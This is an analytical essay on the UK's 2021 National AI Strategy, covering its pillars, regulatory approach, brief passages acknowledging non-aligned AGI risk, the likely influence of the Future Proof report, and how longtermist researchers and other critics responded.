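# The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and its mention of AGI risk

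## What the National AI Strategy was and who produced it

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI) in British research, business and public services. Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, presented it to Parliament in September 2021 as Command Paper 525. She and Kwasi Kwarteng, the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, signed the foreword, which was headed "Our ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". Dorries's department (DCMS) described the strategy as the country's first in a written statement of 22 September, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). It also said that the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small unit it shared with Kwarteng's department, would publish a further plan for carrying out the strategy.

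Most of the strategy's sixty-odd pages deal with skills, data, computing power, investment and regulation, but in a short passage near the end the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, though the government did not define the term. Non-aligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour depart from what people intend or value. Non-aligned AGI is an important concern for longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future, partly by preventing human extinction, is a leading moral priority.

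### From industrial policy to a national strategy

The strategy grew out of industrial policy. In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, later a vice president at Facebook, completed a review for the government on how to grow the British AI industry. A month later Theresa May's government published its Industrial Strategy as a White Paper, a document that sets out firm policy proposals, often before legislation. The Industrial Strategy made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" in which the country aimed to lead the world.

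On 26 April 2018, ministers announced the *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement between the UK government, companies and universities. It was worth up to £0.95 billion, though ministers described it as a £1 billion deal. Up to £603 million of this was newly allocated, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The new money included almost £300 million of private investment and more than £300 million of government funding for research (UK government, 2018). The deal paid for doctoral places and fellowships, and created the two bodies behind the later strategy, the Office for AI and the AI Council.

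The immediate push for the strategy came from the UK AI Council, which published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021. The roadmap made 16 recommendations, drawing on the Council's members and more than a hundred other experts. The recommendations included assured long-term funding for the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), a ten-year programme of advanced training, better access to data, and public scrutiny of automated decisions. None of them mentions AGI, but the Council urged the government to plan "for the next 10-50 years", a longer horizon than the strategy's own.

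The AI Council's AI Roadmap mainly called for a national strategy, because the government could not act on every recommendation at once and needed to set priorities and a time frame. The Council also noted that other countries were spending heavily, citing €3.1 billion committed by Germany up to 2025 and €1.5 billion pledged by France up to 2022. It advised the government to "double down" on what Britain had already begun.

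### The Office for AI and the AI Council

The Office for AI was a team of civil servants. According to Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018), its first task was to deliver the Sector Deal, and its head was Sana Khareghani, a civil servant trained in computer science. By 2021 its brief had widened to AI policy across government. At the strategy's launch, Chris Philp, who had become technology minister the week before, credited the Office with leading the work. Philp (2021) said in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit* that the Office's staff had spoken to hundreds of organisations and individuals since the Roadmap appeared.

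The Office for AI was small for the size of the plan: *Algorithm*, a showcase of British AI that it published after the strategy, listed 18 people on its team, including Khareghani. The strategy made the Office responsible for overall delivery, but much of the work belonged to the Ministry of Defence, the health service, the Intellectual Property Office, or UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. The Office could coordinate, commission studies and chase progress, but it did not regulate anyone and depended on larger departments to do most of the work.

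The AI Council was a committee of outsiders. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of a technology company and of the CogX festival, chaired it from the start. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, published in May 2019, listed among the members Hall, Adrian Smith of the Turing Institute, Mark Walport of UKRI, Chris Bishop of Microsoft, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind. The Council had 21 members by the month of the strategy's publication, judging from the attendance and apologies in the UK AI Council's *AI Council Meeting Minutes 09 September 2021* (2021). Suleyman had left by then, and Lila Ibrahim, also of DeepMind, had joined. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was an adviser to the Office, as the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) confirms.

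The UK AI Council's *AI Council Terms of Reference* described the body as "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament gave it powers. Ministers invited its members, who served unpaid and as individuals for terms of up to three years. They met quarterly and gave about two days a quarter to the work. They were to advise, share expertise and look ahead for new AI technologies and their effects. The Council's only leverage over the government was that a department had to respond to a recommendation by the next meeting, though it did not have to agree.

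The terms also left the Council close to the people it advised. Civil servants from the Office for AI arranged its meetings, took its minutes and advised on its annual priorities, while the strategy tasked it with "holding the government to account" for the promised actions. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists the Council's three main areas of focus as skills, data-sharing and public understanding of AI, including "tackling negative perceptions" of the technology. Alarm about AI was not part of its original purpose. The Council lasted until June 2023.

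### Three pillars and a timetable

The government based the strategy on three assumptions about the coming decade. The first was that progress in AI would depend on access to people, data, computing power and finance, and that there was worldwide competition for all of them. The second was that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, but that some sectors and regions would miss the benefits unless the state acted. The third was that regulation would have to keep pace with a fast-changing technology. The government matched each assumption with a "pillar", its word for a group of policies.

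The strategy's first pillar was investment in the long-term needs of the AI "ecosystem". The government wanted more researchers, data and computers. UKRI was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme to connect work that the government described as rich but "siloed". The Office for AI and UKRI would study how much computing capacity the country needed, after an earlier official report had suggested that Britain lagged behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany. The government also planned new visas, including one that graduates of top foreign universities could get without a job offer. It justified these partly with surveys, one of which found that 69% of vacancies in AI and data science were hard to fill.

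The second pillar was about spreading AI to all sectors and regions. According to research the government cited, 27% of British organisations had adopted AI in their business processes and 33% neither used it nor planned to. It proposed that the Office for AI and UKRI run a joint programme for industries with high potential but little use of AI. The government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, gives energy and farming as examples. The Intellectual Property Office would consult on copyright and patents, including ways to make it easier to use protected works in developing AI. Separate strategies for defence and for health and social care would follow.

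The third pillar was governance. The government promised a White Paper on regulation and a pilot of an AI Standards Hub, which would coordinate British participation in writing global technical standards. It also promised a roadmap for "AI assurance", which means checking and certifying AI systems much as auditors check accounts.

A summary table listed the 39 actions under all three pillars by date, with ten for the next three months, fifteen for the next six, and fourteen for the next twelve months "and beyond".

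| Pillar | Next 3 months | Next 6 months | 12 months and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in the AI ecosystem | Framework on access to data | Review of computing capacity; new visa routes | National AI Research and Innovation Programme; review of semiconductor supply chains |
| Benefits for all sectors and regions | Consultation on copyright and patents; Defence AI Strategy | Research on how AI spreads through the economy | Joint programme for sectors that use little AI |
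| Governing AI effectively | AI assurance roadmap | White Paper on regulation; pilot of the AI Standards Hub | Updated guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector |

The near-term column mostly lists publications and consultations, which a small coordinating unit can reasonably complete in three months. Research programmes come later, as do the actions closest to the AGI passage. Horizon scanning for AI safety, meaning organised monitoring for early signs of new risks, is in the six-month column, and work on catastrophic risks is in the last column.

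In *National AI Strategy*, a commentary from the weeks after the strategy was published, lawyers at the firm CMS pointed out that only a minority of its policies were time-bound commitments. They worried that readers might mistake the whole strategy for a "to-do list". The criticism seems fair, because the column headed "12 months and beyond" has no end date, so an action listed there could be delayed for years without missing a deadline.

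### Regulation through existing regulators

Britain had no general law on AI in 2021, and the government had decided against one. In 2018 it had agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". Existing regulators were to deal with AI in their own fields, with the Information Commissioner's Office responsible for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for financial services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical products.

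The government gave several reasons for keeping this approach. The harms of AI often extend older harms, such as discrimination, and it is hard to say where the AI part of a system begins. AI has so many uses that somebody must work out the details case by case, even under a general law. Regulators had already begun to act, and could keep acting faster than the government could agree on one regime for every sector. Finally, the effects of AI are intertwined with those of other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms, so it may be better to regulate a risky use as a whole.

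Unusually for a launch document, the government also listed problems with its own approach. Regulators might impose contradictory requirements on a company that worked in several sectors. Their overlapping mandates left it unclear who was responsible and allowed some issues to "fall between the gaps". Debate might focus too narrowly on what prominent laws already covered, especially data protection, when the risks of AI were much broader. International bodies might also set the rules before Britain had a consistent position. The problem of gaps applies directly to AGI. A medicines regulator deals with AI in medicines and a financial regulator deals with it in finance, but a highly general system whose dangers belonged to no particular sector would have no obvious regulator.

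The government left the matter to a White Paper, promised for early 2022, which would weigh three main options: removing some existing rules, keeping the sector-based approach but giving regulators more flexibility, or adding AI-specific principles or rules that applied across sectors. But Philp said on launch day that the government would keep regulatory intervention "to a minimum" and generally use existing structures, which made a strong version of the third option look unlikely from the outset. CMS drew a similar inference from the government's other digital policies. It expected any legislation to rest on broad principles and perhaps to differ considerably from the European Union's approach.

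### Past spending and new money

At the launch, the government said that it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014. This figure was not the strategy's budget. It included £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service, £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles, £372 million that the state-owned British Business Bank had put into AI companies, £172 million for a computing centre, and up to £100 million for centres to train doctoral students. Those centres were also part of the 2018 Sector Deal, so adding the deal to the £2.3 billion would count some of the money twice.

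The government gave no overall sum for the actions in the new strategy. The Council had wanted a ten-year programme to scale up advanced training, but the government committed to "continue supporting existing interventions". This was partly because the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a Spending Review, and the next was due on 27 October, five weeks after the launch. CMS noted that the level of funding was unclear and hoped the review would settle it. In its slides on delivering the strategy, the government also left the level of investment in AI to an Action Plan that it would publish after the review.

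## What the strategy says about AGI and where the passages came from

The government discussed AGI in two passages totalling roughly 600 words. "The longer term" is on pages 17 and 18, in the introductory part of the strategy. "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" is on page 60, at the end of the pillar on governance. Neither the foreword nor the executive summary mentions AGI.

### "The longer term"

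The UK government wrote that, since the 1950s, periods of hype about AI had given way to "AI winters" because the promised results always remained "about 20 years away". AGI might therefore "seem like a science fiction concept", it said, but concern about AI safety and "non-human-aligned systems" was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

The government then said that its "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing systems. It nevertheless took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, to take seriously the possibility of AGI and "more general AI", and to direct the technology "in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". The last of these commits the government to far more than the others. Officials can watch a technology without influencing it, but they need money, rules or research of their own to direct it, and the passage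 contains no plan for any of them.

In the rest of the passage, the government wrote that full AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but that AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet had done "long before any system 'wakes up'". The phrase "wakes up" is misleading because it suggests that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious. People who worry about alignment are mainly concerned with what a capable system aims at, and a system could pursue a harmful aim without being conscious. The government ends the passage by acknowledging a responsibility to look at "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" as well as the threats from existing AI that people can use for both good and harm.

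The web version of the strategy gives the full text of the three notes that support the key sentences. The strategy cites a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", for the words "non-human-aligned systems". It cites *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping advanced AI under human control, for the claim about the fringes of the field. Both are mainstream references for the worry about alignment. The word "existential" appears in the two passages only in the article's title.

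The third note cites a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to support the phrase "human-aligned direction". Officials seem to have used "aligned" both in the technical sense of giving a machine the right goals and in a looser sense of AI being consistent with good values in general.

### "AI risk, safety, and long-term development"

The passage on page 60 is firmer. In it, the government took seriously the *risk* of non-aligned AGI, rather than the *possibility* of AGI as on page 17, and said such AI would mean "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world. It did not describe these changes or explain how they might happen. The next sentence is about dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

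A little further on, the government distinguished "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The distinction matters because police, intelligence agencies and export controls can help to stop bad actors, but an unsafe system would remain dangerous even if everyone who used it had good intentions.

The government then listed its commitments. The table below combines them with the related entries in the strategy's opening summary of key actions and in the list of ten actions at the end of the pillar. "Narrow" AI means systems built for one kind of task.

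| Action | Who was to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning for AI safety | Not stated | 6 months |
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks across government | Office for AI, as coordinator | None |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | "The government" | None |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Not stated | "12 months and beyond" |
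| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government, with the national security agencies | None |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act against "potentially concerning actors" | "The government" | "12 months and beyond" |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies | Authors of the coming National Resilience Strategy | None |
| Support safety through research on AI theory | National AI Research and Innovation Programme | "12 months and beyond" |
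| Set out how the armed forces will develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | 3 months |

The last four rows link AI safety to laws and programmes that the government was running or planning for other reasons. The National Security and Investment Act, for example, lets ministers intervene when a buyer or investor in a sensitive industry might threaten national security. This could keep a hostile company away from a British AI laboratory without making the laboratory's own systems safer.

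The fifth row, on security, is ambiguous. To "consider" AI "as a top-level security issue" could mean treating it as one, or only discussing whether to do so. In its introduction, the government also called building on Britain's strengths in AI a "top-level economic, security, health and wellbeing priority", so the adjective alone does not show that officials had singled out the dangers of AI.

### Two lists that do not match

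The summary of key actions and the list of ten describe the work on catastrophic risks differently. In the summary, the government would work with national security, defence and researchers to learn which public sector actions "can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the list, it would work with the same partners to learn "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The list's wording is more ambitious because it aims to prevent these risks rather than mitigate them. It also leaves out the goal of advancing AI and isn't limited to public sector actions.

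Of the summary, the list and the passage on page 60, only the summary mentions horizon scanning, and only the summary omits the assessment by the Office for AI. The deadline for horizon scanning also differs between versions of the strategy. It is in the middle row of the summary, which covers the "next 6 months" in the printed version and the "next 6-12 months" in the web version.

These omissions may just be slips from a hurried edit, but they mattered in practice because the government had asked the AI Council to hold it to account for the strategy's actions. Anyone checking progress against the list of ten would have missed horizon scanning, and anyone using the summary would have missed the Office's assessment. Neither list contains the term AGI. The strategy's prose mentions non-aligned AGI, but its actions refer to "long term AI safety and risks" and "catastrophic risks", so the government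 could have completed all of them without studying AGI.

The government defined AI as machines that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially when they learn from data how to do so, but it did not define AGI. It referred to more advanced systems as "Artificial General Intelligence", "full AGI" and "more general AI" without saying how these terms differed. This matters for monitoring, because nobody can report that a technology is getting closer to AGI without a definition of AGI.

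The government also attached no money or measure of success to the safety actions. It promised to publish quantitative indicators for the strategy as a whole, but did not say that any would cover safety. Most of the verbs in the safety actions are "assess", "evaluate", "understand" and "consider", all of which a department can satisfy by writing a report.

### Earlier official statements

The actions were weak, but the passages departed from what British public bodies had previously published about AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces British concern about catastrophic risks from AI to about 2012, when companies such as DeepMind were making rapid progress. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book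 about that danger. Legislators had other concerns; in 2016 the House of Commons science committee wrote about bias and the need for predictable systems, and recommended further study before any regulation.

The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), the report of a committee set up to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI, went further and played down the long-term risk. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the committee had discussed "superintelligent machines" but concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The government's statement that concern about AGI was not confined to the fringes reads almost like a reply. But the statement did not reverse government policy, because a select committee speaks for its members and not for ministers.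 The government also kept much of the committee's order of priorities by putting existing systems first.

Boris Johnson, who was Prime Minister when the strategy appeared, had raised the subject two years earlier. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He also said that people had controlled the great inventions of the past, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age".

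Ritchie and colleagues interpret this speech as a return to the most extreme risks, though they add that it led to no immediate policy. That interpretation is generous, because Johnson spent most of the speech on surveillance, data ownership and censorship, and mentioned the terminators in the same passage as limbless chickens and tiny robots that multiply inside human cells. He then rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and said he was "profoundly optimistic" about technology. He proposed common global principles for new technologies and invited other countries to a summit in London, but he said nothing about machines with the wrong goals. The strategy's account of the risk, though brief, is therefore more exact than his.

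The evidence does not establish that Britain was the first country to put AGI risk into a national strategy. Ritchie and colleagues note that a section near the end of the strategy proposed work on catastrophic dangers, but they do not describe it as a first. They do show that it was unusual. The European Union's 2018 plans emphasised data protection, fundamental rights and ethical standards, and in 2021 an American commission on AI and national security concentrated on competition with China.

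### *Future Proof* and the strategy

The government did not name the people who wrote the AGI passages, so the evidence about where the passages came from is circumstantial. The best evidence comes from a report published three months before the strategy. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) urged the government to prepare for "extreme risks", meaning both global catastrophes and threats to humanity's survival. Toby Ord was a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) who had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the London think tank that published the report, and both had worked in government. The chapter on AI drew on Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Jade Leung of the American AI company OpenAI, and Markus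 Anderljung of FHI.

Ord and colleagues wrote that the next step was to embed extreme risks in government plans, including the "upcoming AI strategy". They left climate change and nuclear security aside and concentrated on AI and biological threats, which they thought received much less attention from policymakers. They argued that a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" was an extreme risk, and cited a survey of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040.

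Ord and colleagues proposed £600,000 a year for foresight and for tracking progress in AI research, including a team inside government to develop ways of measuring that progress. They proposed £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, modelled on the American TechCongress scheme. They also proposed £35 million a year for computing power that would be free to people working on AI safety and alignment or on socially beneficial uses of AI.

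All three subjects appear in two consecutive sentences on page 60 of the strategy. The Office for AI would evaluate "technical expertise in government" and "the value of research infrastructure", and the government would take "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". "The longer term" also uses "extreme risks", the central term of *Future Proof*, so the match is close for such short passages.

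However, the strategy's commitments match the proposals by Ord and colleagues in subject much more than in substance. Ord and colleagues wanted the government to hire experts, and the government undertook to find out how much expertise it had. They wanted it to buy computing power for safety research, and it undertook to consider the value of research infrastructure. This was probably because the Treasury had not yet settled departments' budgets, so officials could promise to study things but not to pay for them. Price does not explain the difference for the experts and the tracking, which together would have cost £2.1 million a year.

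Other proposals in the AI chapter have no counterpart in the AGI passages. Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, to test AI systems for flaws for as long as they are in use, at a cost of £200,000 a year, and to change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They objected that the existing definition set a standard so close to human-level intelligence that no system under development could meet it.

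Officials could also have chosen the same subjects without drawing on *Future Proof*. Several organisations were already tracking progress in AI, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, and people often complain that governments lack technical expertise. The pandemic had made ministers more receptive to warnings about rare disasters. The government had already promised, in its 2021 Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy, to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events. The AI chapter of *Future Proof* also refers to "human-level" AI, not AGI, so the strategy's use of "AGI" probably came from somewhere else.

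### Claims of influence

A participant on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, where many longtermists discuss their work, claimed less cautiously that *Future Proof* had "influenced UK government policy at the highest levels" and gave the strategy's section on AGI as an example. The participant was replying to a request for cases that might convince a sceptical friend that people can deliberately reduce existential risk, in a thread whose title begins *What are the best examples of object level work that was*. The participant cited no draft, meeting or witness in support. The claim seems to rest on the order of events and the similarity of the two texts, and a request for success stories is likely to attract generous claims.

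The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)'s own account of its work with the government is about the Defence AI Strategy, which the Ministry of Defence published after the National AI Strategy. CLTR wrote that it had commented on parts of earlier drafts, and it welcomed the commitment to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats", including "extreme and even existential risks". The first phrase also appears word for word on page 60 of the National AI Strategy. Defence officials had apparently borrowed it and made it stronger. CLTR's access to the people drafting one strategy makes it more plausible that it had some access to those drafting the other, but the shared phrase cannot show who first wrote it.

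*From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the strategy's section on catastrophic dangers without crediting *Future Proof*, even though Anderljung contributed to the earlier report and co-wrote the later paper. Modesty or lack of space could explain the omission as easily as a lack of influence.

### The AI Council and the Prime Minister

The AI Council had a more formal part in preparing the strategy. Its *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) cover an online session on 9 September, thirteen days before the strategy's publication. A deputy head of the Office for AI presented the three pillars and the actions under each. Members then discussed the strategy's timing, its relation to the Spending Review, its "overall narrative and themes", the need to benefit every sector and region, and their own role in carrying it out. The minutes do not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

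Some of those present probably had views on AGI. Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind and Marc Warner of Faculty attended as members, and Logan Graham of 10 Data Science, the data team in Downing Street, attended as an observer. People from leading AI companies and the Prime Minister's office could therefore comment on the strategy shortly before it came out, but their attendance doesn't show that any of them asked for the AGI passages. The minutes don't mention AGI, which proves little either way, because they reduce a discussion of the whole strategy to a single sentence, and "narrative and themes" could cover almost anything. The actions had already been drafted and publication was less than two weeks away, so members were more likely to be reacting to the text than writing it.

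On the day the strategy was published, Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The quotation shows that Ord's ideas had reached the Prime Minister or his speechwriters. But Johnson was preparing for that November's climate summit in Glasgow, and he applied Ord's remark to the destruction of the environment. He mentioned AI once, as one of several green inventions, for its use in producing more food.

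## How longtermist researchers and others judged the AGI passages

Longtermist researchers welcomed the AGI passages almost immediately, while most other commentators ignored them. The two groups were judging different parts of the strategy, so their disagreement is largely indirect.

### The welcome from Oxford and Cambridge

Within days of the launch, Toby Ord of FHI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, issued a joint statement calling it "particularly pleasing" that the government saw a need for rigorous thinking about the longer-term challenges of AI. They argued that any transformative technology may bring unprecedented risks as well as benefits, and that the government was "taking a leadership position" by recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage them. They named four commitments as important: horizon scanning, monitoring of progress, research on AI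 safety, and more computing capacity for academics. The government now had to fund these in the Spending Review, about a month away. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh also offered their institutes' help with the work on catastrophic risks.

This praise was generous to the government, which had promised to study computing needs rather than to buy academics more capacity, and had offered little on safety research beyond work on AI theory. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh may have described the commitments as they hoped they would turn out, which is one way to hold a government to vague promises. They also had an interest in the matter, since Ord had co-written *Future Proof* and both men worked at institutes that officials were likely to call on when they looked for "leading researchers". Their praise may well have been sincere, but they had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

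On 27 September, five days after the AI strategy was published, CSER responded to the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on a National Resilience Strategy. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) quoted the government's statement about non-aligned AGI and its promise that the Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks. The eight authors, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, called this "a key step". The AI strategy had already named the resilience strategy as the place to review emerging technologies. Maas and colleagues wanted the Cabinet Office to explain how the resilience strategy related to the AI strategy and others like it.

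They had reason to worry about that link. In its July call for evidence, the Cabinet Office had expected very little planning for "statistically unlikely" existential risks, because it might "not be practicable for Government to plan for them". Two months later, other government departments said they took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously.

Maas and colleagues thought the Cabinet Office's position was untenable. A risk can be improbable and still worth planning for. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies plan for it. Small yearly risks also add up. They cited models in which the chance of nuclear war is as high as 1.17% a year. At that rate, if each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one nuclear war over 76 years, roughly a lifetime, is about 59%. Some threats that will probably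 do serious but limited damage, such as climate change, also carry a small chance of global catastrophe.

Maas and colleagues listed unaligned AGI among the existential risks but gave no yearly probability for it, and these figures are all for other dangers. Even a small annual risk would matter over a lifetime because it accumulates, but without an estimate for AGI, this argument leaves open whether AGI poses such a risk.

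The Cabinet Office also expected organisations such as CSER and FHI to play an "important role" in monitoring existential risks. Maas and colleagues asked what kind of reports it wanted and how it would respond if a report warned that a risk had suddenly grown. They were right to ask about its response, because monitoring achieves little if nobody has to act on the results.

Nearly all of what Maas and colleagues recommended on AI would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI. They wanted the government to invest in ways for others to verify developers' safety claims, especially for systems that ran critical national infrastructure. Examples included outside audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for reporting safety flaws, shared records of accidents, and secure hardware. They also wanted a permanent system for measuring AI, which would track research activity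 and results on standard tests, assess how mature AI was in particular fields, and check deployed systems continuously for harm. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Maas and colleagues considered too slow and piecemeal. With better measurements, officials could intervene earlier and use lighter measures than regulation. For military AI, they asked for better risk assessment and clear lines of responsibility in procurement.

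Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the subject again in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a short Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brief written with Angus Mercer of CLTR. It probably dates from 2022, since they refer to the 2021 Integrated Review as "last year's". They counted the AGI sentence as progress and wrote that the government had affirmed the risk "for the first time". But they also asked the government to improve foresight, track progress in AI and bring in more technical experts, all of which *Future Proof* had requested before the strategy existed. They evidently did not think the strategy had settled these matters.

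The brief also identified a gap in how the government handled risk in general. The National Security Risk Assessment, which officials use to compare threats to the country, looked only two years ahead, and a parliamentary committee had complained that it neglected risks that emerge over a longer period. The assessment would not cover the "long term risk" of AGI, however seriously ministers took it. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer proposed a longer horizon, a chief risk officer with the power to hold departments to account, and an independent institute to audit the whole system.

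### The case that the passages were marginal

Ritchie and colleagues, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025, found that the strategy's plans for regulation had barely changed focus since the House of Lords report of 2018. The government was still mainly concerned with bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. It left potentially catastrophic risks to future work proposed in a section at the end.

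This judgement carries weight because Ritchie and colleagues take the risk seriously. They want a regulator for the most advanced AI development, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, had contributed to *Future Proof*. However, they were writing about regulation, and the government's actions on AGI were mostly research, monitoring and security work. Their judgement is therefore compatible with Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that it was valuable for the government to acknowledge the risk.

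In a harsher version of the argument, the whole strategy is a signal to investors, allies and rivals. A government that wants to look like a serious AI power has reason to mention every serious subject, and a few sentences are enough to cover AGI. They show that somebody in Whitehall knew the literature, but they may not have changed what anybody did.

The government's launch of the strategy fits this reading. Its press release quoted fifteen people, from the technology minister and the chief scientific adviser to executives at NVIDIA, GSK and Rolls-Royce. Neither their remarks nor the rest of the release mentioned AGI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was glad to see "the scale of the opportunity" recognised. Adrian Smith, for the Alan Turing Institute, wrote of "responsible, safe, ethical and inclusive AI research", which could apply to existing systems as well as future ones. People quoted at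 a launch are expected to be positive, so these remarks are poor evidence of what the fifteen believed, but the absence of AGI suggests that the government did not consider it one of the strategy's selling points.

Kaushik (2021), in *UK's roadmap to AI supremacy*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, listed the Office for AI's assessment of long-term risks last among seven tasks under the governance pillar. Kaushik did not comment on the assessment and concluded only that people would have to "wait and watch" how the government carried out the strategy.

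### Present harms and practical delivery

People who worked on the effects of existing AI systems commented at length on the strategy but did not discuss its passages on AGI. The fullest response came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data, AI and society. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) described regulation as the missing link in British AI policy and summarised all three pillars of the strategy without mentioning AGI.

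Their case for concentrating on the present is strong. Organisations already used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or public benefits, and in many cases nobody had shown that the systems were fair or accurate. After workshops with outside experts, Farmer and Parker described harms to individuals, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, as well as growing economic inequality and damage to democracy from surveillance and voter manipulation. They wanted Parliament to act before the harms occurred by passing AI rules that applied in every sector. They argued that by the time a harm becomes clear, the system causing it may be so much a part of economic life that it is very difficult to regulate.

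That argument applies at least as well to AGI. Farmer and Parker made a related point about regulation. They expected a "gradual shift from narrow to general AI", which would make it impractical to regulate sector by sector because regulators would keep disputing which of them was responsible for a system. Here they treated more general AI as a reason to reorganise British regulation, not as a catastrophic danger in itself. They also complained that the government had invoked values such as fairness and democracy without defining them well enough to guide anybody or turning them into clear actions, a complaint that a longtermist could also have made about the phrase "human-aligned".

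Other critics wrote more briefly. Thomas (2021), in *IFOW responses to UK Government AI Strategy*, welcomed the strategy on behalf of the Institute for the Future of Work, but also wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act and new digital rights for workers. The campaign group Drone Wars objected in *Military applications at centre of Britain’s plans to be AI superpower* (2021) that the government was putting military uses at the centre of the AI industry and preparing to loosen the protection of personal data. It thought the promise of "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" should alarm anyone who wanted meaningful control over AI companies. It also noted that the mainstream media had shown curiously little interest in the strategy as a whole, so the lack of public debate about AGI is not surprising.

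Wim Naudé, an economist at University College Cork, told Tech Monitor that national AI strategies were "unashamedly optimistic", concealed the loss of privacy, and might mainly benefit the technology giants. Naudé dismissed the AI of the time as a "glorified regression technique", useful at the margin but without much impact. Anyone who believed this would have seen little point in preparing for AGI, though Naudé did not draw that conclusion in the interview. This view of the technology has aged badly, but the complaint about who profits does not depend on it.

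Some academics mainly questioned whether the government would act on the strategy. The University of Birmingham's *The National AI Strategy* praised the government for following the recommendations of earlier reports, which had come out of wide consultation with researchers. But the strategy contained no new investment, and the university's verdict was "ambitious intentions, awaiting investment". The university was somewhat encouraged that October, when the Chancellor promised to fund 2,000 scholarships for master's students in AI and double the number of awards for leading researchers, though neither was specifically for work on safety.

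### Where the views part

Nearly everybody wanted funding. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Thomas and the University of Birmingham all looked to the Spending Review for it, although they hoped it would pay for different things. It is harder to say whether the acknowledgement of AGI risk was worth anything without funding. People could quote the published sentence, as Maas and colleagues did to the Cabinet Office within a week. It may also have made the subject respectable for civil servants, three years after a Lords committee had played it down. But the sentence required nothing of the government, and a government praised for acknowledging a risk may feel less pressure to do more.

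Later budgets and staff lists can show whether officials did the promised work. Showing that the sentence itself made a difference would require internal papers or testimony in which officials cited it as a reason to hire people or spend money. The strongest evidence would date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, because the release, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, intensified doubts about Britain's approach regardless of what the strategy had said.

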